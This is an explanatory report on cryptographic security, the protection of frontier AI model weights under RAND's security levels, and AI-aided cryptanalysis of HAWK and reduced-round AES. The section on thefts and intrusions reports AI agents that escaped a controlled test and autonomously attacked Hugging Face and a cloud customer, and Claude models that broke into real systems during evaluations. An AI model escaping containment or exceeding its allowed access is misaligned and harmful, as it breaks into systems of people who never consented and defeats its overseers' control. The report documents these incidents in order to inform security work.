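# Information-theoretic and computational security for AI model weights and secrets

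## How does security based on hard problems differ from security based on missing information?

Cryptography is the study of keeping information secret, and showing where it came from, when other people want to read or forge it. It offers two kinds of security. Computational security holds against an attacker with limited computing time. The scrambled message, or ciphertext, contains enough information to work out the original, but doing so would take longer than any attacker has. Information-theoretic security holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, because nothing the attacker has seen contains enough information to work out the original.

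Most protection of digital secrets today is computational, including most of the protection around frontier AI models. The most valuable part of such a model is its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. Computational security depends on hardness assumptions, which are unproved beliefs that certain mathematical problems have no fast solution. In 2026, AI systems overturned several beliefs of this sort and began to weaken some working cryptography, so it now matters more which safeguards depend on them.

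### Perfect secrecy

The exact definition of the stronger guarantee dates from 1949, when Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, asked how a cipher would fare against an enemy with unlimited time and manpower. Shannon assumed that this enemy knows the whole method and lacks only the key, which the sender and receiver share. Before intercepting anything, the enemy has some idea of how likely each message is. A cipher has perfect secrecy if the interception leaves all of those probabilities exactly where they were. With M for the message and C for the ciphertext, the condition is that for every possible m and c

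Pr[M = m | C = c] = Pr[M = m].

The left side is the probability of message m once the attacker has seen ciphertext c, and the right side is its probability beforehand.

The one-time pad meets this condition. Its key is a random string of bits as long as the message, and the sender uses it only once. The sender encrypts the message by combining it with the key using XOR, which produces 0 where their bits agree and 1 where they differ. The message 1011 with the key 0110 gives the ciphertext 1101, and XORing the ciphertext with the same key restores the message. An attacker who intercepts 1101 might try all 16 four-bit keys.

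| Key tried | Message it gives |
|---|---|
| 0000 | 1101 |
| 0010 | 1111 |
| 0110 | 1011 |
| 1001 | 0100 |
| 1101 | 0000 |
| the other 11 keys | the other 11 messages |

Every four-bit message appears exactly once in the list, and all the keys were equally likely, so every plaintext fits the ciphertext equally well. Each message had a 1/16 chance of producing 1101, and the overall chance of seeing 1101 was also 1/16, so Bayes' rule leaves the probability of each message unchanged. An attacker who was 70% sure beforehand that the message was 1011 is still 70% sure. A faster computer would produce the list of 16 messages sooner, but it wouldn't change these probabilities.

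Shannon conceded in a footnote that the enemy still learns that a message was sent. To prevent this, he proposed including a "blank" among the possible messages, to be enciphered and sent when there is nothing to say.

### Why the key must be as long as the message

Suppose the two sides protect the four-bit message with a three-bit key. There are only eight possible keys, so an attacker who tries them all gets at most eight messages. The attacker can therefore rule out at least eight of the 16 possible messages. Because the probability of those messages has dropped to zero, the secrecy is no longer perfect.

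Shannon's general proof uses the same kind of counting. Under any one key, different messages must go to different ciphertexts, or the receiver could not decrypt them, so there are at least as many ciphertexts as messages. Under perfect secrecy, any message could have produced any of those ciphertexts. A single message needs a different key to produce each one, so there must be at least as many keys as messages. There are 2^n messages of n bits, so there must be at least 2^n keys, which requires a key at least n bits long.

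The key can be somewhat shorter than the message if the messages follow known statistics, as English text does. The sender can compress them first, and the key then needs to match only the information that remains. Shannon showed that no system with perfect secrecy can use less key than this. The two sides must therefore deliver as much key as the total compressed length of every message they will send. Shannon thought such systems suitable for correspondence between the highest levels of command, or for cases with very few possible messages, such as yes or no. A file of weights that runs to terabytes would need far more key than either of these uses.

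### What "unconditional" leaves out

Cryptographers also call information-theoretic security "unconditional", meaning only that it doesn't depend on the attacker's computing power. The one-time pad, for example, still needs a key that is random, secret and never reused.

Boaz Barak's textbook chapter *Cryptography* describes the best-known failure of a one-time pad. The Soviet Union relied on one-time pads for confidential traffic, and US intelligence knew by 1941 that such a cipher was unbreakable in principle. But the Soviets struggled to produce enough key and used some of it for more than one message, which violated the conditions of Shannon's theorem. The US Army's Venona project, founded in February 1943, discovered the reuse that October. Over 37 years it exposed hundreds of agents, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

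Failures of randomness are harder to notice. In 2006 a programmer removed a line from the Debian version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption package, because it triggered a warning. For the next two years, the only unpredictable input to its keys was the process ID, a small number that the operating system assigns to each running program. In 2012 two research teams scanned public keys on the web and found that about 4% were easy to break, mostly because routers, printers and similar devices lacked good sources of randomness. These systems relied on computational security, but a one-time pad generated on the same machines would have been just as weak.

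Perfect secrecy also protects a message only from being read. An attacker who can alter a one-time-pad ciphertext in transit can change the message without the receiver noticing, unless the sender and receiver add a separate check for tampering.

### What a short key costs

AES, the usual example of modern encryption, can protect terabytes of data with a 128-bit (16-byte) key. Shannon's bound rules out perfect secrecy when the key is so much shorter than the data. Shannon also divided the size of the key by the redundancy of the language to estimate how much ciphertext an attacker needs before only one sensible reading remains. The estimate is about 30 letters for a simple cipher that swaps each letter of English for another, and roughly 55 letters for a cipher with a 128-bit key. Beyond that point, the ciphertext contains enough information to determine the message, and the protection lies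 entirely in the work of extracting it, which Shannon treated separately as "practical secrecy".

Barak's *Cryptography* shows how a short key can create that labour. The construction starts from a one-time pad and replaces the long random key with the output of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random key into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from a truly random one. An attacker would learn nothing if the pad were truly random, so an attacker who can learn something must be reacting to a difference between the generator's output and real randomness, and could serve as a fast test for that difference. The cipher is therefore secure if no such test exists. The proof depends entirely on that assumption, and security proofs for short-key encryption in general also depend on assumptions of this kind.

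Computational security relaxes Shannon's definition by considering only attackers with limited running time and by letting them do very slightly better than chance. Yevgeniy Dodis, in *Shannon Impossibility, Revisited*, proved that a key shorter than the message requires both relaxations. Cryptographers had long assumed this, but Dodis could find no clean proof in print.

Let K be the number of keys, N the number of messages, and ε the attacker's permitted advantage. First suppose that the attacker's time is limited but ε must be exactly zero. Dodis considers an attacker who has barely enough time to read a message and a ciphertext and check whether they are a particular pair (m, c). If every such test must have zero advantage, then the probability of each ciphertext is the same whichever message is encrypted. This is perfect secrecy, so K must be at least N.

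Suppose instead that ε may be positive but the attacker has time to try every key. The attacker suspects a particular message and checks whether any key decrypts the ciphertext to it. If the ciphertext does encrypt that message, some key always will. For an unrelated ciphertext, K keys yield at most K of the N messages, so the suspected message appears with probability at most K/N. Security requires these two probabilities to differ by at most ε, so K ≥ N(1 − ε). Even when ε is one half, which makes the cipher too leaky to be useful, the key can be at most one bit shorter. If decryption may fail with a small probability γ, the two bounds become N(1 − γ) and N(1 − ε − γ), which are only slightly lower.

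With both concessions, a 16-byte key can protect terabytes of data, provided the hardness assumption is true. The attacker's chance of success never reaches zero, if only because a lucky guess could find the key; for AES with a 128-bit key, a single guess has a one in 2^128 chance of being right. The two guarantees also differ over time. Someone who records a computationally protected message can keep it and wait for a better attack, whereas a recorded one-time-pad message reveals no more after fifty years than on the first day, as long as the pad stays secret.

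### The basic tools

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. AES is a block cipher, so each key selects one reversible scrambling of fixed-size blocks of data. To anyone without the key, that scrambling should look like one chosen at random. AES is fast, so it is used for most of the encryption of disks, files and network traffic. It does not give two parties who have never met a way to establish a shared key.

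Public-key cryptography lets strangers communicate securely over an open line without first sharing a secret key. Each party keeps a private key secret and can give the matching public key to anyone. Ralph Merkle proposed the idea in 1974 as an undergraduate at Berkeley, and Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the field's founding paper in 1976. RSA, one of the main systems, relies on the difficulty of undoing multiplication. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify 'Master Problem' Underlying All Cryptography* gives a small example: multiplying the primes 6,547 and 7,079 takes a little work, but a person given only their product, 46,346,213, would struggle to find them. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, and elliptic-curve systems rely on a different problem. In practice, two computers use public-key methods to agree on a symmetric key, then switch to a symmetric cipher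 such as AES. No public-key encryption can be information-theoretically secure, because an attacker with unlimited time could always search for a private key that fits the public one.

A digital signature uses a key pair to show who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since, rather than to hide its contents. The holder of the private key computes a short value from the file, and anyone with the public key can check it. Computers use signatures to check that a software update comes from the manufacturer. An attacker who can forge signatures doesn't need to decrypt anything, because the target computer will install the attacker's program as a genuine update.

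Hash functions have no key. A hash function reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint, often 256 bits, and nobody should be able to find two files with the same fingerprint. Such pairs exist because there are far more possible files than fingerprints, so this security also depends on how much computation it takes to find one. Signature schemes usually sign the fingerprint rather than the whole file, so a practical way to find matching pairs would endanger signatures even if the signing method were sound.

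### What a security level measures

In the textbook *Cryptography*, Douglas Stinson (1995) measures computational security by the effort the best algorithm needs to break a system. Cryptographers express that effort as a power of two, so 128-bit security means about 2^128 operations, or 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try 2^128 keys.

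For a good symmetric cipher, the security level in bits is close to the key length, because no known attack is much faster than trying every key. RSA keys have to be much longer than their security level because known factoring methods are far faster than trying every possibility.

In practice, "best" means best known. A security level reflects the attacks people have found so far, so a new attack can lower it overnight, but it can't rise unless somebody changes the system. In the strict sense, cryptographers call a cipher "broken" if someone can attack it with less work than its claimed security level requires, even if the attack is impractical. For example, an attack that reduced the work from 2^128 operations to 2^120 would break a cipher, although the machine above would still need about 42 billion years to carry it out.

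### Why nobody has proved these tools secure

The obstacle is the largest open question in computer science, whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows moderately with the input size n, like n² or n³ but not 2^n. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly, however long they take to find. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Lance Fortnow, Computational Complexity blog, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than going through all the possible groups. If P equals NP, every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

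Finding a key is a problem of this type, because a computer can quickly check whether a given key turns a message into a given ciphertext. Barak's chapter shows that if P equals NP, no cipher with a key shorter than its messages is computationally secure. In that case, once the messages are more than 100 bits longer than the key, there are always two messages that a fast attacker can tell apart from their ciphertexts more than 99% of the time. A proof that a short-key cipher is computationally secure would therefore also prove that P differs from NP.

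Whether P differs from NP was still an open question as of 3 December 2026. Fortnow believes they do differ, but he sees no good approach to a proof and does not expect one in this lifetime "by man or machine". A reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability that P differs from NP at 96% and would not guess whether a proof was a day or years away.

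Such a proof would not be enough for cryptography, because it would show only that some instances of some problems are hard, while a cipher has to be hard to break for nearly every randomly chosen key. Fortnow points out that P could differ from NP and software could still do well on the cases people care about, or that the two could be equal through an algorithm too slow to use. Cryptography needs a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to carry out and hard to reverse. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers know how to build private-key encryption, signatures and pseudorandom generators from any one-way function, but have not proved that one exists. Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass of Cornell showed that one-way functions exist exactly when an older problem, estimating the length of the shortest reasonably fast program that prints a given string, is hard for enough strings. Their result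 does not show that any function in actual use is one-way. These functions also rest on separate assumptions, so a fast way to factor numbers would have no bearing on those that don't rely on factoring.

So the case for any particular assumption is largely that many capable people have attacked the problem and failed. That evidence lost some of its value in the autumn of 2026, when AI systems refuted three hardness assumptions within about a month. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), by Fortnow's co-author Bill Gasarch, reproduces a defence of all three that Gasarch had drafted two years before, which gives the long record of failed attempts as the first reason to believe each. One assumption was that the work of finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers must grow as n². Anthropic found a method that grows as n^1.9992. Another was that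 finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points takes n³ steps, and Anthropic brought that down to n^2.9995 for whole-number distances. An OpenAI model disproved the best known of the three, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that testing whether a certain kind of logical formula with n variables can be made true takes time 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero.

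None of these results breaks a cipher. For a list of a million numbers, the first saves about 1% of the steps, before counting overhead. Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer's memory could hold an input that large. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) adds that the result brings nothing new for NP problems such as the travelling salesman. Aaronson's confidence that P differs from NP fell from 97% to 95% on the news, then rose to 96% in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture. That adjustment seems about right for P versus NP, but the news is less reassuring about individual hardness assumptions, because decades of failed human attempts turned out to be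 weaker evidence than they had seemed.

### Physical isolation

A third kind of protection involves no key and no hard problem. If a computer is kept in a guarded room with no network connection to the outside, an arrangement known as an air gap, a distant attacker has nothing to intercept and decrypt. This protection depends on facts about buildings, hardware and people, such as whether the door locks, whether the machine contains a forgotten radio, and whether the technician has taken a bribe. Mathematics can neither prove nor overturn these facts, so someone has to check them in person, and do so repeatedly because they can change.

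Information-theoretic and computational security both depend on physical security more than their mathematics suggests. In Shannon's diagram of a secrecy system, the ciphertext may travel by radio, where anyone can intercept it, but the key travels by a route that is assumed to be safe from interception, "for example by messenger". With a one-time pad, the key that needs protecting is as long as the message, and AES reduces it to 16 bytes. Either way, the key is stored somewhere, and anyone who can get in and read it can decrypt the message without breaking the cipher.

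## What has to be kept secret around a frontier model, and how is it guarded today?

A company that trains frontier models holds secrets that range in size from terabytes of weights to a single password. Size matters because a thief has more ways to get a small secret out than a large one.

| Asset | Rough size | Needs secrecy? | Needs protection from alteration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Hundreds of gigabytes to terabytes | Yes | Yes |
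| Secret and private keys | 128 to a few thousand bits | Yes | Yes |
| Passwords and login tokens | Tens to hundreds of bytes | Yes | Yes |
| Training methods | A few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code | Yes | Yes, where they exist as code |
| User data | Kilobytes per conversation, terabytes in total | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | Terabytes | In part, since much of it is public | Yes |
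| Public keys, software updates, security logs | Bytes to gigabytes | Often not | Yes |

A model's size on disk is its number of weights multiplied by the bytes each one takes. At two bytes each, 100 billion weights fill 200 gigabytes and a trillion fill two terabytes. The American research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, cited an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 was terabytes in size, and expected later models to be much larger.

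Encrypting the weights shrinks the secret to the size of the key. Even a 256-bit AES key can be written on a slip of paper as 64 hexadecimal characters. A thief would also need the encrypted file, but the key is far easier to smuggle out.

Training methods can be nearly as small. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the attention mechanism behind modern language models, an idea compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Such ideas are valuable because they reduce the computation needed for training. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers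 to use it. Encryption can protect the documents and code that describe a method, but not what a researcher remembers.

For some assets, alteration is a greater danger than disclosure. Anyone may read a public key, but an attacker who replaces it with their own can pass off malicious software as genuine. Much training data comes from public websites, so there is little point in hiding it. But poisoned text in that data could give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Weights need protection from both disclosure and alteration, because a thief can run a copied model and a saboteur can alter the one the company uses.

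### Why weights are awkward to protect

Nearly all the expense of making a model goes into producing one file, its weights. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, and might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The thief can then run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

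The size of the weights helps the defender somewhat, because terabytes take time to move and an unusual transfer that large is easier to notice than a leaked password. But size doesn't stop someone inside the building, since a pocket-sized drive can hold several terabytes.

Weights are harder to protect than a file in storage because they are in constant use, and every group of machines that runs a model needs its own copy. RAND considered five settings that need protection: training, research on trained models, the company's internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. In *Security*, a talk that FAR.AI published, the head of a group working on stronger standards said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit between buildings, but a chip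 has to decrypt them to compute with them. Confidential computing is meant to protect them during computation by encrypting the running machine's memory and denying the machine's operator access to it.

Most people who work with a model do not need to read the whole weight file, so the company can give them a narrow interface that runs the model or carries out an approved experiment without letting them copy the weights. RAND considered weights easier to protect than architecture or training data partly for this reason.

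### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and five colleagues, introduced the five-level scale that much of the discussion now uses. Each level, from SL1 to SL5, describes a system that can withstand one class of attacker. These levels are unrelated to a cipher's security level, which is measured in bits.

The levels come from expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 routes by which someone might steal weights. The experts helped rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each route was for each class of attacker. As a rule, a defence against a route belongs to the lowest level whose attackers were rated above 1 for that route. Each class, as reprinted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, sets an upper limit on what one operation can draw on.

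| Class | People | Time and budget | Examples | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with some professional skill | Days, $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months, $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
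| OC4 | 100, with state support | A year, $10 million | Many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000, some with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years, $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the strongest states | SL5 |

The leading states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so an attack of that class is routine work for them.

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. At SL3, the first level to cover insiders, the company keeps its weights in a central store on dedicated machines, and authorised staff reach them only through software designed to make copying difficult. Sensitive operations need approval from more than one person. Outside specialists regularly test the defences by trying to break in, staff search the premises for intruders and hidden devices, and two independent layers of security protect the weights.

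At SL4, RAND assumes the attacker has a large stock of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the maker), so it no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. The company isolates the stored weights and uses hardware to cap how fast data can leave (an egress limit). It also adopts confidential computing where available, bans devices near the equipment, occasionally tests its employees' integrity, and increases the number of independent layers of defense to four.

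For SL5 the number is eight, and stored weights move to a network with no outside connection. Nobody has unsupervised access. Engineers verify key hardware components mathematically, and the company either makes its own hardware and software or buys from a very short list of suppliers. Lost encryption keys cannot be recovered. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. Systems at the first four levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them.

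RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to do so. The isolation rule exempts production use, because a model that answers customers over the internet can't run on a network with no outside connection. RAND called for research into specialised hardware that might protect these deployed copies.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether to cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to the low tens, which some considered unnecessary or unworkable. The top levels are best read as informed guesses about what would be enough, because nobody has tested a complete SL5 system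 against the attackers it is meant to stop.

Few of the 38 routes involve attacking cryptography. The others include bribery, extortion, burglary, compromised suppliers, forgotten extra copies of the weights, and malicious devices such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. RAND warns that strong defenses against one category of attack do not make up for a gap in another. Replacing a sound cipher with an unbreakable one would therefore leave most of these routes open, although a failure of the underlying cryptography could make several of them easier at once.

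### Work towards level 5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has tried to turn RAND's top security level into something companies can build. It released the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Anthropic's deputy CISO, a former Google DeepMind CISO and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), but being listed does not imply endorsement.

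The draft avoids the problem of serving customers by focusing on a company that is close to automating AI research and whose best models earn more by doing research internally than by serving the public. Such a company could put development, training and internal use behind an air gap.

Within that isolated network, the weights sit in smaller "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single building. Only code that the company has tested, signed and specifically allowed can run there. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to prevent theft even if the other defences fail, so larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites.

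Traffic between buildings in the wider network passes through two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, under an NSA "Rule of Two". If one product has a flaw, the other still protects the traffic, but if both use the same algorithm, breaking it would defeat both. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a long-distance link can withstand a state attacker, even with several devices in series.

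In the draft, staff fall into five tiers with increasingly strict vetting, and anyone in the top tier who enters the secure area works under a two-person rule. A private employer can't investigate people as a government can, and the task force does not know whether private vetting will be enough.

The draft, version 0.1, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips with the right security features. The aim is for companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. According to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, the planned next steps include implementation guidance and work with NIST, the US standards agency. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* argues for a national programme with the same goal.

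After consulting 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define a separate scale for protecting training methods, with five "insight security levels" against the same attacker classes, and list 44 routes of attack. The experts worried most about employees who talk too freely at conferences, former staff, and recruits planted by a rival. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At the top levels, this could restrict researchers' travel and conversation, and would probably disrupt daily work more than guarding weights does.

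### What the companies promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the security its models need as they become more capable. Its "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs) are separate from RAND's levels despite the similar numbering. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution, with security measures meant to protect the weights against non-state attackers. The same month, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude "sophisticated insiders" and insiders working under a state's influence from the ASL-3 security standard. The footnote had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

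OpenAI and Google DeepMind also tie security to capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, calls for stronger security controls once a model reaches the "High" capability threshold. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, also revised in 2025, recommends RAND levels for its capability thresholds.

Anthropic said in a risk report that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). It described sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer met that standard. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) dates the 186-page report to 14 August 2026.

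Outsiders reach similar conclusions. In the *Financial Times* report that Faisal was summarising, published on 4 December 2026, two people familiar with the matter placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that neither was "even fully" at that level. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts frontier companies at roughly level 3.

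Anthropic's objection is reasonable, since outsiders can't count a company's independent layers of security. But its own documents also support the assessment it objects to. RAND's level 3 requires protection against insiders, including senior researchers with wide access, while the ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of RAND's level 3. The public evidence about OpenAI is thinner and comes mostly from the unnamed sources.

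### Thefts, leaks and intrusions

The known leaks of weights came through people who had legitimate access. RAND reported in 2024 that a leading model had leaked irreversibly at least once, and perhaps twice. Meta gave its Llama model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week a copy was circulating online. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked one of its models. Encrypting the stored files would not have prevented either leak, because the recipients were meant to be able to use them.

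*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access at Anthropic to reach Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was releasing only to selected users, on the day it launched. Access to a model is less useful to an attacker than its weights, because the company can cut off access once it notices. The article also reports that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology. Internal messages are a likely place to find training methods.

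Attackers elsewhere in the technology industry commonly break in through stolen credentials and software flaws, and RAND gives examples of attacks that would work just as well against an AI company. The breach of LastPass, which stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had issued a fix more than two years earlier.

In 2026 AI systems began to carry out intrusions themselves. On 16 July Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). Reuters reported that the same agent, which had escaped from a controlled test, also compromised a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes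 three incidents, reported on 30 July, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during evaluations. A configuration error at an outside evaluator had left the models connected to the internet.

People with AI assistance have also become more capable. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI with a Claude model's help. RAND measures the strength of its attacker classes in people, months and dollars, and warned in 2024 that the feasibility of some attacks could change substantially. If a few people with a good model can now do the work of a much larger team, a company that was safe from OC3 attackers in 2024 may not be safe from them today.

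A rival can also copy some of what a model does without access to its weights. In distillation, the rival collects many of the model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had accused Chinese AI firms of trying to extract and replicate Claude's abilities. Encryption can't prevent this, because the rival is a customer and customers have to be able to read the answers.

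When the route into an AI company has become public, it has usually been someone's legitimate access or a badly configured system. The public record probably understates what states have done. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most long-running intrusions go undetected for years.

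## What has AI-aided cryptanalysis achieved in published work?

Cryptanalysis is the study of how to defeat cryptography. Some attacks exploit mistakes in the code that implements a cryptographic method, and others exploit weaknesses in the method's mathematics. A company can patch its own code within days, but a mathematical weakness affects every product that uses the method, and manufacturers may need years to replace the method in their chips and protocols.

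On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks by Claude Mythos Preview, the company's restricted model, on the mathematics of cryptography. The model had already found flaws in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared packages of code that programs use to encrypt data, but these were all programming errors, and until then many people thought that AI threatened only the code.

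### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, which could break most of today's signature schemes if they become large enough. Its security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its designers entered it in a competition for additional signature standards that NIST opened in 2022. HAWK passed two rounds of expert review over two years. In May 2026 NIST advanced nine candidates to the third round, and HAWK was the only lattice scheme among them, according to The Hacker News (2026).

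Mythos Preview found, developed and checked a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack recovers the private key, which lets the attacker forge signatures. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, cryptographers had expected key recovery to take about 2^64 operations, and the new attack needs about 2^38. At a billion operations a second, this reduces the time from 585 years to less than five minutes.

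HAWK-256 is a practice target that the designers provided for other cryptographers to attack. For HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for real use, the work needed to break it fell from 2^150 to at most 2^108, by the measure in HAWK's own specification. For HAWK-1024 it fell from 2^288 to at most 2^182. Even 2^108 operations would take about 10 million years on a machine that performed a billion billion a second. HAWK is therefore broken in the cryptographer's sense, but nobody can carry out the attack on the versions meant for use.

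Anthropic estimated that HAWK's keys would have to double in size to regain the lost security, which would remove much of the scheme's appeal. Anthropic sent the attack to the designers in June. They reviewed it and withdrew HAWK from the competition, and NIST's status page recorded the withdrawal in July, according to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026). No product used HAWK, so no software had to change. The attack depends on a symmetry particular to HAWK's lattice and does not affect the other candidates or lattice cryptography in general. Anthropic took those up in separate papers later in the year.

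The human contribution was small. The researcher who ran the project had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on project management, such as how to track ideas and which software to use to check them. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the central idea as infeasible, and another found a way to make it work.

Competitions like NIST's exist to expose such weaknesses before anyone depends on a scheme, and human cryptographers have found them in other late-stage candidates. One of these, SIKE, could be broken in an hour on a laptop. But human cryptanalysis of this quality requires specialists, and there are few of them. The AI-aided attack on HAWK took a week and needed only a non-specialist and a sum that many organisations could afford.

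### AES and other ciphers with fewer rounds

AES-128 encrypts a block of data in ten rounds, each of which applies the same scrambling step. Nobody has come close to a practical attack on all ten rounds, so cryptographers measure their progress on versions with fewer. The difficulty rises steeply with the number of rounds. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best published attacks take roughly 2^16 operations for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven.

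Mythos Preview made the best earlier attack of its type on seven-round AES 200 to 800 times faster, which lowers that version's security level by eight to ten bits. On his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green called the HAWK and AES results "very different in quality", but added that specialists in the two areas might see them differently.

Nobody could supply the data this attack needs. The attacker must choose 2^105 blocks of data and have the target encrypt every one under the same secret key. A device that encrypted a billion billion blocks a second would take about 1.3 million years. Even with the data, the attack would defeat only a weakened version of the cipher that nobody uses, and it does not affect the full ten-round version.

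The model did almost all of this work too. In early runs it declined to look for better attacks on AES, on the grounds that "there's nothing easy to find" in such a heavily studied cipher. A researcher told it to look for new ideas anyway, then sent three more substantive messages over the next three days, mainly telling it not to switch to an easier cipher or settle for a minor result. The central idea came at the end of those three days. The project took about a week and, like the HAWK attack, cost roughly $100,000.

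Checking the result took far longer. A program can test the HAWK attack by running it against a random key, but nobody can run the AES attack, so people had to verify the argument by reading it. Two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic expects human checking to become the bottleneck as models produce more results of this kind.

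The company also reported early results for other ciphers. In the most striking result, an attack on just over half the rounds of LEA, an international standard for low-power devices, went from impossible in practice to taking less than an hour.

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Best earlier attack | Attack found by Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | 200 to 800 times slower | Impractical; needs 2^105 chosen blocks |
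| LEA | 13 of 24 | 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 operations | Fewer than 2^30 plaintexts; under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 | More than 2^70 pairs of plaintexts and 2^90 decryptions | Practical |

When it published these results, Anthropic was still working out exactly how much data the LEA attack needs and why it works better on some keys than others. The model also sped up attacks on the stream cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1, but by less than a factor of ten.

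### CryptanalysisBench

The work on HAWK and AES devoted a large budget to each chosen target. Fluri and colleagues, from ETH Zurich, several other universities and Anthropic, instead tested models on a wide range of methods with modest budgets. Each of the 191 tasks in their benchmark is a real cryptographic method with no weaknesses planted for the test. Nearly all the methods come from four NIST competitions, starting with the one that produced AES in the late 1990s, and most are entries that lost.

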